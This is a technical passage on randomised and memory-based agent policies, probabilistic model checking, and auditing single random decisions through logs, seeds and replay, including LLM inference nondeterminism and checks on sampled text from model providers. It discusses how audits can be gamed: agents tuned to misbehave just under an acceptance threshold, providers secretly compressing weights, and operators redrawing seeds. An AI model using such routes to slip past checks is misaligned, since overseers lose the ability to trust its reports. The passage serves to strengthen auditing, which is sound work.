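Drawing a fixed rule at random when the run starts also makes the rest of the run deterministic, but it is not a substitute for drawing an action at random at every step. In the two-state example with equally likely starts, it returns −9, compared with 0 for flipping a fair coin at every step. Kuhn's theorem guarantees that the two methods are equivalent only for a player who remembers everything. Such a player has a separate instruction for every history, so a plan drawn at the start can be "A, then B, then B". A memoryless robot with a single observation has one instruction, so it can draw only "always A" or "always B".

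Choosing a random seed at the start of a run randomly selects one deterministic plan that follows a clock. This single draw reproduces the behaviour of fresh draws at each step because the plan's action can change from step to step.

A controller can randomise its starting node, its actions and its move to the next node, and *Hierarchical POMDP Controller Optimization by Likelihood Maximization* (2012) describes these with separate probabilities. A one-time draw randomises only the starting node. Main and Randour proved that this is less expressive than fresh draws for agents with finite memory, but it can still be useful once an agent has some memory. In the two-state example, an alternating agent that begins with A gets a return of 8 from one start and 10 from the other, and these returns swap if it begins with B. Choosing the first action with a single coin toss gives the agent an expected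 return of 9 from either start.

### How far randomness can stand in for memory

For some goals, randomness replaces memory completely. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives a game in which the player must keep returning to each of two places. A deterministic player needs memory to know where to go next, but a memoryless player who chooses each place with positive probability succeeds with probability one. Similarly, a patrol robot could choose which of two rooms to check by tossing a fair coin each time. It would miss a particular room on all of its next ten visits with probability 1/1,024, whereas a robot with one bit of memory can alternate and never miss a room twice in a row.

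In Carr and colleagues' example with "up" and "down", randomness can only partly replace memory. Randomising raises a memoryless agent's chance of success from 2/3 towards 1, but never to 1, while a deterministic agent with memory always succeeds. That agent needs to remember the previous observation, which identifies the one state where going down is a mistake. It also needs to remember whether it has seen the look-alike states an odd or even number of times, so that it can alternate between up and down in the other two.

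Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009), in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, work out how much memory different goals require. If the agent only needs some chance of reaching a target, a memoryless policy that picks every action with equal probability is enough, because it follows any possible path with positive probability. A deterministic agent may need memory that grows in proportion to the number of states. However, the uniform policy's chance of success may be tiny. If only one path of 20 steps leads to the target and there are four actions, the policy follows it about once in a trillion attempts, even when the environment adds no uncertainty.

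If the agent must reach the target with probability one, or stay safe forever with probability one, randomising no longer removes the need for a large memory. Randomised and deterministic policies may both need memory that grows exponentially with the number of states. The agent might have to track which set of states it could be in, and a problem with 20 states has about a million such sets. These are worst cases, and the corridor needs only one bit, but a designer cannot count on randomisation to replace memory when the safety requirement is strict.

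### What an agent has to remember

More recent work examines what the memory must contain. In *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026) prove a lower bound on the return an agent loses when its memory has only *B* bits. The bound depends on how often the agent faces histories that need different actions under the same observation, how much a wrong action reduces the return, and how much uncertainty remains about which history occurred. Differences between histories that call for the same action don't affect the bound.

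In their main example, a target moves at random round a ring of *K* positions, and the agent earns 1 whenever it names the current position. With probability *q* it sees the position, and otherwise it sees only how far the target has just moved. If these readings are reliable and 2^*B* divides *K*, the smallest possible loss is exactly

γ(1 − *q*)/(1 − γ) × (1 − 2^*B*/*K*).

Take 16 positions, *q* = 0.2 and γ = 0.9. An agent with enough memory earns 10.

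| Bits of memory | Smallest possible loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.75 |
| 1 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 0 |

Each added bit of memory helps twice as much as the one before, so a designer who tries one bit and sees little improvement could wrongly conclude that memory doesn't help. The limit also applies to agents that randomise and agents whose rules change with time, so neither randomness nor a clock recovers any of the loss in this problem.

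In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that works in several environments without knowing which one it is in. For example, a robot might serve two buildings with identical halls, where it must go east in one building and west in the other. They prove that if the robot does nearly as well as possible in both buildings, the contents of its memory when it reaches the hall must differ between them.

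They also give a minimum for this difference. Suppose a good policy always reaches the hall after five steps, a wrong turn costs 10, γ = 0.9, and the robot's return is within 1 of the best possible in each building. The two distributions of memory contents must then differ by at least 0.66 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If the buildings are equally likely, someone who knew how to read the memory could tell which building the robot was in at least 83% of the time.

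### Are deterministic policies easier to audit?

Van Zuijlen and Antunes describe their deterministic policies as simple to implement and predictable, which is fair for a lookup table with one action for each observation and time step. But a deterministic policy is not necessarily easier to audit than a randomised one. The table below compares four policies for an agent with ten observations and four actions.

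| Policy | What specifies it | What the action depends on besides the observation |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised, memoryless | 30 free probabilities | A fresh random draw |
| Deterministic, three-step clock | 30 actions | The point in the cycle |
| Deterministic, four memory nodes | 40 actions and 40 next nodes | The current node |
| Simple recurrent network, 64 hidden units | About 5,000 weights | 64 numbers computed from the run so far |

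The case for the randomised table is that an auditor can read all of it. It lists every action the robot might take in the hall and the probability of each. The policy is memoryless, so nothing the robot saw earlier can change these probabilities. With a model of the environment, the auditor can calculate the chance of any outcome exactly, because the policy and the environment together form a Markov chain.

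A recurrent network with reproducible arithmetic always gives the same action after the same sequence of inputs. But the auditor can't read its rule from 5,000 weights, and it may act differently on two visits to the hall because of something that happened long before. Repeating a test confirms what the network does after one history and leaves millions of others untested. Yamin and colleagues' result implies that the hidden state of a successful network must contain certain information, such as which building it is in, but does not show an auditor where to find that information among the state's 64 numbers.

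However, an auditor can check a single action of a deterministic policy. If the alternating robot goes right twice in a row, it has broken its rule. A robot that goes right with probability 0.586 could do the same while following its rule, so the auditor can learn almost nothing from one action about whether the robot is following it. An auditor can also check single actions of a recurrent network, as long as someone has stored its weights and all its inputs since the start of the run.

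Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing a small randomised policy with a large deterministic one. Small controllers offer most of the benefits of both. *Risk-Averse Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) notes that a finite-state controller and an environment with finitely many states together form a finite Markov chain. The auditor can then evaluate the policy by solving one linear equation for each pair of state and node, or 800 equations for 200 states and four nodes. *My Brain is Full* (2013) also finds that writing a policy as an explicit controller makes it very easy to evaluate. In the corridor, a two-node controller is as short as the randomised table, reaches the goal in about a quarter of the time and lets the auditor check every move.

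An auditor may see that a robot goes east in node 3 of its controller without learning what node 3 stands for. Kutay and colleagues point out that when a search algorithm builds a controller, its nodes record whatever proved useful in the search and need not correspond to any belief about the environment. Their own method builds each node around a probability distribution over the hidden states, such as "70% likely to be in the first hall". They designed it to make better use of limited memory, and report that it beat comparable methods across 11 test problems. It also gives each node a meaning that an auditor can compare with the robot's true position in a test.

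## Predicting what a randomised policy will do

In the corridor of three look-alike squares, the best memoryless robot goes right with probability 0.586 at every step. Someone who knows this probability exactly still can't be sure what the robot will do next. The best guess is always that it will go right, and that guess is wrong 41% of the time.

The policy does show which actions have a probability above zero, a set called its support. If the support at "hall" contains only east and west, the robot will never choose north there. With a model of the environment, an observer can also calculate how often each outcome will occur, such as a run that lasts more than 50 steps. Someone deciding whether to deploy the robot usually cares more about what it might do and how often than about its next move, though a person standing in its way needs to know the next move.

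### The policy and the environment as a Markov chain

Fixing the policy leaves no choices open in the model. The probability that the environment moves from state *s* to state *s′* is then

*P*(*s*, *s′*) = Σₒ *O*(*o* | *s*) Σₐ π(*a* | *o*) *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*).

The probability of moving from state *s* to another state is an average over what the agent might observe in *s* and what it might then do. These probabilities define a Markov chain that covers the randomness of both the policy and the environment. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) uses the same formula for an agent that sees the state. In its example, the policy chooses "up" in state A with probability 0.3, and "up" leads from A to B with probability 0.2, so this action contributes 0.06 to the probability of moving from A to B.

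For the corridor, the chain looks like this:

| From | To square 1 | To square 2 | To square 3 | To the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square 1 | 0.414 | 0.586 | 0 | 0 |
| Square 2 | 0.586 | 0 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Square 3 | 0 | 0.414 | 0 | 0.586 |

The robot can't tell the squares apart, but whoever does the calculation can.

Expected times come from linear equations, as in the earlier calculation of the 11.66 steps. The chance of ever reaching a given state comes from similar ones. Suppose that going left from the first square sends the robot down a stairwell instead of leaving it where it was. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are its chances of reaching the goal from the three squares, and *p* is the probability of going right, then

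*x*₁ = *px*₂,

*x*₂ = *px*₁ + (1 − *p*)*x*₃,

*x*₃ = *p* + (1 − *p*)*x*₂.

For any *p* between 0 and 1, the solution has *x*₂ = 1/2 and therefore *x*₁ = *p*/2. At *p* = 0.586, the robot reaches the goal in 29% of runs and falls in 71%. These proportions are exact if the model is right, although nobody can predict which runs will end in a fall.

### How long the corridor takes

An average of 11.66 steps gives little information about the slowest runs. We can find how common they are by starting the robot in the first square of the original corridor (without the stairwell) and applying the table repeatedly. After two steps, the robot is in the three squares with probabilities 0.515, 0.243 and 0.243. On the third step, 0.243 × 0.586 = 0.142 of all runs reach the goal. Repeating the calculation for later steps gives the following figures.

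| Number of steps | Runs that take longer |
|---|---|
| 3 | 86% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 4.9% |
| 50 | 0.58% |
| 100 | 0.003% |

More than half of all runs finish within nine steps, but about one in 170 takes more than 50.

The decline soon becomes regular. After the first few steps, the robot is in the first square in about 45% of the unfinished runs, in the second in 37% and in the third in 17%, and these proportions hardly change from then on. Only a robot in the third square can finish on its next move, and it does so with probability 0.586, so each step ends about 10.1% of the remaining runs. From the tenth step on, the chance that a run takes more than *n* steps is about 1.207 × 0.8989ⁿ.

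A designer can use this formula to set a time limit. With a limit of 67 steps, the robot will run out of time in slightly fewer than one run in a thousand. Any limit leaves some risk, because the robot could draw "left" any number of times in a row.

### Model checking

For larger problems, software does these calculations. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm take a model and a property written in a formal language based on probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), and compute the probability that the property holds. For the corridor, the query P=? [F<=50 "goal"] computes the probability of reaching a state labelled "goal" within 50 steps, which is 0.994.

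Gross and Spieker apply this to trained randomised policies. Their inputs are a model of the environment, the policy and a safety property, and the procedure has three steps:

1. Starting from the initial state, the program looks up the policy's action probabilities, keeps every action with a probability above zero and adds the states to which those actions can lead. It repeats this for each new state until it finds no more.
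2. It weights the transitions by the action probabilities, which gives the Markov chain.
3. Storm computes the probability of the property on that chain.

The program needs only the policy's output in each state, so the method works for a neural network of any size. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) points out that a simulation estimates the probability from a sample of runs, whereas Storm calculates it for the whole chain, up to a small numerical error.

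An earlier method saved time by following only the most likely action in each state. Gross and Spieker compared it with their own method on three small games.

| Game and outcome | Most likely action only | Actual randomised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses the road safely | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Avoidance: collides within the time limit of 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Crazy Climber: ever hits a falling object | 0 | 1 |

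In Crazy Climber, where a player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects, the shortcut made a policy that is certain to be hit look perfectly safe. An auditor should therefore not accept a test of a policy's most likely actions as a test of the policy. The collision probability of 1 in the table doesn't show how soon the player is hit, because the query has no time limit and even a small risk adds up to certainty if it keeps recurring. A query with a time limit, as in Avoidance, is more informative.

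Including every possible action makes the program slower. For Avoidance, it had to build 15,625 states instead of 625, and took 1,325 seconds instead of 1.5.

Auditors can also use model checkers to answer more detailed questions. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) analyses a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. With the best strategy, they win with probability 0.63. If the raven gets to within one step of the orchard at some point, their best chance is 0.32. The best strategy for winning gets all the cherries picked before the raven arrives with probability 0.77, while a strategy designed for that purpose does so with probability 0.91. An auditor can likewise check a policy against goals that its designer never considered.

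*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) uses a tool that connects trained policies to Storm. The tool removes one of the policy's inputs at a time, rebuilds the chain and recalculates the patients' probability of survival. The change in that probability shows how much the policy relies on the input.

### Limits of size and memory

The number of states grows quickly with the number of things a model describes. Avoidance has 15,625 states, or 25³, which is what one agent and two obstacles would give on a grid of 25 cells. One more obstacle would multiply the number by 25. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes this growth as the main obstacle to checking behaviour over many steps. Gross and Spieker's method also needs a finite set of states and actions, so a designer has to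 divide continuous quantities such as speed into ranges.

Leaving out unlikely branches can limit the size of the tree. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) does this for models that produce a sequence one item at a time, and proves a bound on the resulting error. For example, if the omitted branches have a total probability of 0.001, the true probability of an outcome can exceed the calculated one by at most 0.001.

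A finite-state controller with a few memory nodes is still manageable to predict, but a recurrent network is much harder. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that converting such a network into a finite model scales exponentially with the size of its hidden state. For example, splitting the range of each of 64 hidden numbers in two gives about 18 billion billion combinations.

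An auditor given one memoryless policy and a finite model only has to analyse a finite Markov chain, so it doesn't matter here that finding the best policy for a POMDP is undecidable in general.

### Errors in the model

A model checker's answer can be far less certain than its decimal places suggest, because it depends on the probabilities in the model. In the orchard game, the players' best chance of winning is 0.6314 if the die is fair. Volk and colleagues let the chance of each face be anything between 5/36 and 7/36, instead of exactly 1/6, and the best chance of winning then lies anywhere from 0.43 to 0.80.

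An error in a model can affect predictions of rare outcomes more than predictions of averages. Suppose the designer of the corridor robot assumes that every move works, when one move in ten leaves the robot where it was. The true average is 12.95 steps, 11% more than predicted. But the share of runs that take more than 50 steps is 1.02% instead of the predicted 0.58%, about three quarters more. An auditor who checks the model by comparing average times could easily miss this larger error.

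One remedy is to give a range for each uncertain probability and calculate the worst case. The outcomes' probabilities must still add up to 1. Badings and colleagues give an example with two outcomes, where the good one has a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and the bad one between 0.2 and 0.4. In the worst case, the good outcome has a probability of 0.6, not 0.5, because the bad one's probability can be at most 0.4.

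If the auditor doesn't know which of several environments the robot will face, they can build a chain for each and take the worst result. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking*, tackle the harder problem of finding a deterministic policy that does well enough in all of them. In their example, a beetle must reach its target from any of three starting points while moving in the same direction on all tiles of the same colour, much like an agent that can't tell those tiles apart. Both remedies protect only against errors that someone has thought to include.

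### Guarantees that hold for every draw

Some guarantees do not depend on the action probabilities. The first step of Gross and Spieker's procedure builds a model containing every action in the support and every state those actions can lead to. If the model contains no dangerous state, no sequence of draws can take the agent to one. If it does contain some, a model checker can find the highest probability of reaching them under any choice of actions from the support, which is an upper bound for the real policy.

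Such a guarantee still holds if the random number generator is faulty. If the generator gets stuck and returns the same number every time, the corridor robot may go right forever and the calculated average of 11.66 steps no longer applies, but the robot still won't take an action outside the policy's support.

The designer obtains the guarantee by setting the probability of each dangerous action to exactly zero and rescaling the others to add up to 1. A very small probability isn't enough, because an agent that takes a dangerous action with probability 0.001 per step will take it at least once in 1,000 steps with probability 0.63. Policies trained with the exponential formula give every action a positive probability, so they lack this guarantee until the designer removes the dangerous actions.

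The usual safety checks for neural networks may also need adapting. Marzari and colleagues describe a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. The verifier has to show that, for all sensor readings within a given margin of error, the network scores "left" or "right" higher than "forward". That suffices if the robot always takes the action with the highest score. If the robot instead picks actions at random, using the scores as probabilities, the network could pass the check with 0.4 for left, 0.3 for right and 0.3 for forward, and the robot would still drive into the obstacle 30% of the time.

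Removing an action does little harm if it was left over from training. Under aliasing it can do a lot of harm, because an action that is dangerous in one state may be essential in another that looks the same. In the corridor with the stairwell, the robot must never go left in the first square, but it has to go left in the second to reach the goal. Removing "left" prevents every fall but also stops the robot from ever reaching the goal, while keeping it means the robot falls in more than half of all runs, whatever the probabilities.

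*Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (Zvizdenco, Veiga Bosquetti and colleagues, 2026) has an example that shows the extra time needed. A robot starts at random in one of four places on a line, two on each side of the goal. It can sense its distance from the goal but not the direction, and half of its moves fail. If it chooses between left and right by tossing a fair coin, it needs 10 steps on average. If either action is removed at the places next to the goal, the robot can't reach the goal from one side, so its expected time is infinite. A deterministic robot with memory needs only about 4.74 steps. When a safety rule excludes an action that the robot needs, the better solution is usually to give the robot memory or a sensor, as with the painted mark in the corridor.

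Another option is a shield, a separate component that blocks unsafe actions while the agent runs. Marzari and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small problems with discrete states. Aliasing limits a shield that has only the agent's current observation, because it must block any action that is unsafe in any of the look-alike states. This has the same drawback as removing the action. If the shield has better information, the designer could consider giving that information to the agent.

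### Entropy as a measure of unpredictability

Entropy puts a number on how hard the next action is to predict. For actions with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, it is

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain action has 0. Each decision in the corridor has an entropy of 0.98 bits, so the robot's moves are almost as unpredictable as coin tosses.

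The entropy of a whole run also depends on its length. In the corridor, the entropy of a run is the entropy per decision times the average number of decisions, or 0.98 × 11.66 = 11.4 bits. A robot that goes right with probability 0.05 is much easier to predict at each step, with 0.29 bits per decision. But it takes 82 steps on average, so a whole run has 23.5 bits of entropy.

Entropy doesn't measure risk. A policy that takes a disastrous action with probability 0.001 and a safe one otherwise has an entropy of about 0.01 bits, while a policy that tosses a fair coin to choose between two safe routes has an entropy of 1 bit. An auditor who treated high entropy as a warning sign would flag the second policy and miss the first.

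### When unpredictability is wanted

Unpredictability is a side effect for the corridor robot, but other agents need it. In *Unpredictable Planning Under Partial Observability*, Hibbard, Savas and colleagues (2019) consider an agent on a mission in hostile surroundings, where an outside observer tries to predict its future positions from its past ones. Among the controllers that earn a required expected reward, they look for the one with the highest entropy over the whole path. A higher required reward leaves the agent less freedom to vary its path.

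The paper also shows that memory can make an agent less predictable. In one example with 15 states that all look alike, the agent must reach a target with certainty. A memoryless agent has to choose the same action at every step, since any other would make it fail, so its entropy is zero. If the agent is given memory nodes that count the steps, each extra node lets it randomise safely for one more step, up to five nodes. Adding more than five makes no difference. In the corridor example, by contrast, counting steps made randomness unnecessary.

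More entropy doesn't always mean better protection. Consider a robot that guards two rooms and can check one at a time. If it alternates, an intruder who has watched it can always enter the other room. If it tosses a fair coin, it catches the intruder half the time. Now suppose the first room holds goods worth 3 and the second goods worth 1. The intruder then picks the first room against the coin-tossing guard and expects to steal 1.5. A guard that checks the first room with probability 0.75 reduces the intruder's expected gain to 0.75 in either room, although its policy has less entropy (0.81 bits instead of 1).

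### Predicting a policy by simulating it

Someone with a copy of an agent can run it in advance to predict what the agent will do, but how much this reveals depends on whether the copy makes the same random draws as the original. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, distinguish a simulation that reveals the exact action from one that reveals only the probabilities. Against a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, a player with the first kind of simulation can win every round, while the second kind gives no advantage. If the robot's owner instead picks at random among three robots, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, both kinds reveal the move, because the owner chose the robot before the simulation began.

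The difference matters most when the agent's owner could gain from misbehaviour. In the paper's main example, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, whose robot will handle the money. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000. If it cheats, Bob keeps Alice's $100,000. Without simulation, Bob would have his robot cheat, so Alice refuses to lend. If she can pay $2,000 to learn the robot's exact action, both can do better on average than with no deal.

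Revealing only the probabilities removes this benefit. Once Alice has paid for the simulation, she will lend to any robot that cooperates at least five times in six, because at that rate she breaks even on the loan. Bob therefore has no reason to build a robot that cooperates more often than that. But Alice then can't recover the $2,000, so she has no reason to simulate, and she refuses to lend, as before.

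The outcome changes if Alice can also make a safer, partial loan, with smaller possible gains and losses. If the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, she prefers the partial loan, which is worth less to Bob, so he has a reason to keep the rate at 88%. At that rate, a full loan earns Alice about $5,900 on average, more than the simulation costs. Bob will still sometimes submit a robot that always cheats, but rarely enough that both profit if simulation is cheap. Kovařík and colleagues also prove that simulation of this kind never helps if the robot sees Alice's decision before it acts.

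An auditor who has a copy of a policy but can't reproduce its random draws is in a similar position to Alice. For the corridor robot this hardly matters, because nobody gains from its wrong turns and the probabilities are enough to predict how often they occur. But if an auditor accepts any agent that misbehaves in fewer than one run in a hundred, a developer who profits from misbehaviour has an incentive to build an agent that misbehaves just under that often. The auditor can remove that incentive by requiring that the policy give the harmful action zero probability.

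## Recording and reviewing a single random decision

An auditor can calculate before deployment how often a randomised robot will take a wrong turn, but after a complaint the auditor has to examine one turn it has already taken. Suppose the robot goes east with probability 0.6 and west with probability 0.4 whenever it sees "hall". On one trip it went west and hit a trolley. The auditor can't tell from the probabilities alone whether the robot followed its rule, because the rule allows both turns.

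### Repeating, explaining and checking a decision

Auditability is the extent to which an outside party can establish what a system did, what rule governed it, and whether the system followed that rule. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from transparency (information about the system is available) and explainability (people can understand how the system works). Under its definition, independent evaluators can audit a system that is neither transparent nor explainable if they have the documents and logs needed to compare it with a fixed standard.

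An auditor may want to repeat a decision, explain it or show that it followed the rule, and success at one of these doesn't guarantee the others. A recurrent network with stored inputs can repeat its action exactly, even if nobody can explain it. The hall robot's rule fits on one line, but without a record of the random draw nobody can repeat its turn. A system can also perfectly repeat a decision that broke the rule, for instance because an engineer installed the wrong table.

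Even when a decision is deterministic, its explanation can change from one run to the next. In *From Accuracy to Auditability*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested KernelSHAP, a common tool that estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output by trying random combinations of inputs. They kept a credit-scoring model fixed and ran the tool 30 times for each applicant. On German credit data, with 100 combinations per run, the average overlap between two lists of the top three reasons was 0.76, where 1 means identical lists. An exact method for the same kind of model gave the same list every time. An auditor reviewing a refusal may therefore need the explanation tool's random seed as well as the decision's.

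Zhou and colleagues hold that a decision can be audited only if it can be reconstructed afterwards. A randomised policy can meet this condition if the random number is recorded, because the action follows from that number.

### What the rule can justify

The robot went west because the policy gave west a probability of 0.4 and the random number drawn fell in the range assigned to west. The designer can defend the probability of 0.4 as the one that gave the highest expected return, but there is no further reason why the robot went west rather than east on that trip. A designer who claims that west looked better on that occasion is misdescribing the policy.

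A reviewer should therefore judge the probability assigned to going west, not the direction the robot happened to take. A probability of 0.4 would have been just as good or bad a choice if the robot had gone east and missed the trolley. The designer is still responsible when harm occurs by chance, because whoever approved a small probability of a harmful action accepted that the robot would sometimes take it, without knowing when.

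### Recording and replaying a decision

If the policy runs in software, the operator can store enough to reconstruct every draw.

| Item in the log | Example | What the auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Run and decision number | Run 212, decision 17 | Whether entries are missing |
| Observation | "hall" | Which row of the policy applied |
| Policy version | A fingerprint of the table's file | Whether the robot used the approved policy |
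| All action probabilities | East 0.6, west 0.4 | Whether they match that policy |
| Seed and counter | The seed of run 212, draw 17 | Which random number the robot drew |
| Chosen action | West | Whether it follows from the rest |

The recorded observation has to be the input the policy acted on. A stored camera image is not enough if engineers have since changed the program that reduces it to "hall". The counter gives the draw's position in the generator's sequence. Some generators can compute the 17th number directly, so the auditor can check decision 17 without replaying the earlier draws. Others have to produce the first 16 numbers again, and a single unrecorded draw by another part of the program then shifts all the later ones.

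The replay has five steps:

1. Load the recorded policy version and give it the recorded observation.
2. Compare the probabilities it returns with those in the log.
3. Compute the random number from the seed and counter. Suppose it is 0.73.
4. Convert the number into an action. Below 0.6 means east and anything else means west, so 0.73 means west.
5. Compare this action with the logged one, and the logged one with the robot's movements.

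Different probabilities at step 2 suggest a wrong policy version or a numerical problem. If the probabilities match but the action doesn't, either the robot didn't follow its rule or the log is wrong. If the log is consistent but the robot moved east instead of taking the logged action, the auditor should check the wheels.

A robot that draws a random number from physical noise has no seed. Its operator can log the number, which makes a replay possible, but nobody can confirm later that it came from the noise.

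The operator could also edit the log. Zhou and colleagues describe logs that expose such edits with hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file. It changes if anyone alters a single character, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. Each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so if the operator edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. If the operator sends the latest hash to an outside party every day, it can't rebuild the whole chain without detection. But the chain doesn't show that an entry was true when the operator wrote it.

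### Why a replay can fail

Replay is exact with a small policy table because it only involves looking up a row and comparing two numbers. With a large neural network, the same seed may not give the same result, because the network adds up long lists of rounded numbers. The best evidence of this comes from language models, which choose each token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution.

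At temperature 0, a language model always picks the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Even so, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the model Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when asked the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

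Thinking Machines Lab finds that one user's answer can depend on how busy the server was. A server handles several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. A common explanation had been that parallel processors add rounded numbers in a different order each time, but the usual software already fixes the order for a given batch of requests. The researchers replaced the affected operations with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, this change raised the processing time from 26 to 42 seconds.

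Zhou and colleagues also blame unordered parallel additions in fast versions of attention, the operation that relates tokens to each other. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the documentation for a widely used machine-learning library, supports the other account. It lists these attention routines as deterministic when a model produces output, and as nondeterministic by default only in the backward pass, which is part of training.

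Hardware and software versions, like batch size, can change a model's output. Zhou and colleagues ran three small language models at temperature 0 on one, two and four processors. Ten runs with the same number of processors always gave identical text, but 15–18% of the outputs differed between one processor and four. PyTorch doesn't guarantee identical results across releases or types of processor, even with the same seed. *EigenAI* (2026) reports a developer's test of its own system in which 10,000 runs matched exactly on one type of graphics processor, but the model's scores differed by about one ten-millionth between two types. The log should therefore include the hardware, its configuration and the software version.

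Engineers are working on these problems. LMSYS built the batch-independent operations into SGLang, a system for serving language models (*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). Yuan et al. store a model's weights in 16 bits but calculate in 32, which reduces the rounding errors (*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). An outsider using a model through a provider's interface can't control any of this. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini 20 times at temperature 0, and report that the text and the preferences it expressed varied in about 40–50% of trials (*Chaotic Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation*, 2026).

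Logging the probabilities makes a replay more reliable. The auditor can check that the recomputed probabilities match the logged ones within a small tolerance, and separately repeat the draw from the logged values, which must give exactly the recorded action. Suppose a network gives east a probability of 0.6 on the robot's machine and 0.6000001 on the auditor's. The action changes only if the random number lies between the two, which happens about once in ten million decisions. With the logged probabilities, the auditor can recognise such a case as a rounding error.

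### Checking text that a model has sampled

A language model makes hundreds of draws in one answer, so small discrepancies add up. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) lets a checker use the provider's seed and predict each token from the provider's preceding text, so that one mismatch doesn't cause others. More than 98% of tokens then match. But if exactly 98% matched, independently of each other, only 0.2% of 300-token answers would match throughout, and a checker who required a perfect match would reject nearly every honest provider.

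Their method therefore measures the size of each mismatch. Many systems sample by adding a random number from the seed to each token's score and taking the token with the highest total. Suppose the checker's totals are 2.40 for one token and 2.39 for another. If the provider chose the second, rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.01, but it could hardly explain a gap of 3. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from trusted machines.

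With 300 tokens, this method almost perfectly separated honest providers from simulated ones that had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits, which saves money and can lower quality. In one model, a small change in the sampling temperature, from 1.0 to 1.1, was harder to detect when the honest machines used different processors.

Without a shared seed, the evidence is weaker. A provider can supply fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that it could write any text it liked, run the model on that text and submit fingerprints that pass the check. Cryptographic proofs can cover the whole calculation, but one system they cite takes about 13 minutes to prove each token from a 13-billion-parameter model.

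### How an operator can abuse chance

A successful replay doesn't show that the operator drew the seed fairly. An operator who prefers one of two equally likely outcomes can draw again whenever the other comes up and record only the last seed. With up to three draws, the probability of getting the preferred outcome is 1 − (1/2)³ = 87.5%, and with up to ten it is 99.9%. The replay still succeeds because the recorded seed does produce the recorded action.

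The operator can also search for a seed that gives a series of wanted results. About one seed in a thousand produces a particular sequence of ten coin tosses, and a computer can try a thousand seeds in well under a second. If the seed is already fixed, the operator can compute the coming draws and reorder the cases so that a favoured applicant gets a winning number. It can also abort cases with unwanted results and report them as technical faults.

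Unlike a robot's turns in a hall, a lottery's results can benefit people. The US Diversity Visa Lottery offers about 50,000 immigrants a year the chance of permanent residence, and some applicants have suspected the government of deliberately choosing the winners. The State Department's software apparently took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw. A programming error also led the department to announce wrong results for the 2012 lottery.

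Publishing the code would not have removed the suspicion. *Accountable Algorithms*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that anyone can check a public deterministic rule with known inputs by running it, but that random draws and private inputs make this harder. An outsider who ran the visa lottery's code on the full list of applicants would have drawn different winners.

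### Taking the draw out of the operator's hands

An operator can commit to a secret seed by publishing the seed's hash before the cases arrive. It reveals the seed afterwards, so that anyone can check it against the hash. The seed has to be long, because a computer could hash all of the about four billion 32-bit seeds, find the secret one and predict every draw.

The commitment prevents the operator from redrawing after the cases arrive. But an operator who can guess the cases can still try thousands of seeds before publishing the hash, so part of the randomness should come from a source the operator doesn't control. The blog Educated Guesswork describes a public draw in which the organiser publishes a numbered list of names, an algorithm and a method for computing the seed. Everyone must be able to verify the seed, but nobody can be able to predict it at that point, and no likely cheat can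 control it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, uses lottery results or the last digits of share prices to select volunteers for its nominating committee.

Public numbers suit a lottery held once, but they would let an intruder predict a guard robot's patrols. The operator can instead compute each draw as the hash of its committed secret, a public number that appears later, and the case number. The operator can't pick a secret to get the draw it wants because it can't foresee the public number, and an intruder can't predict the draw without knowing the secret. If the operator has to number the cases before the public number appears, reordering them afterwards has no effect. The operator could still refuse to reveal the secret after an unwelcome result, so the rules should treat a refusal as a breach.

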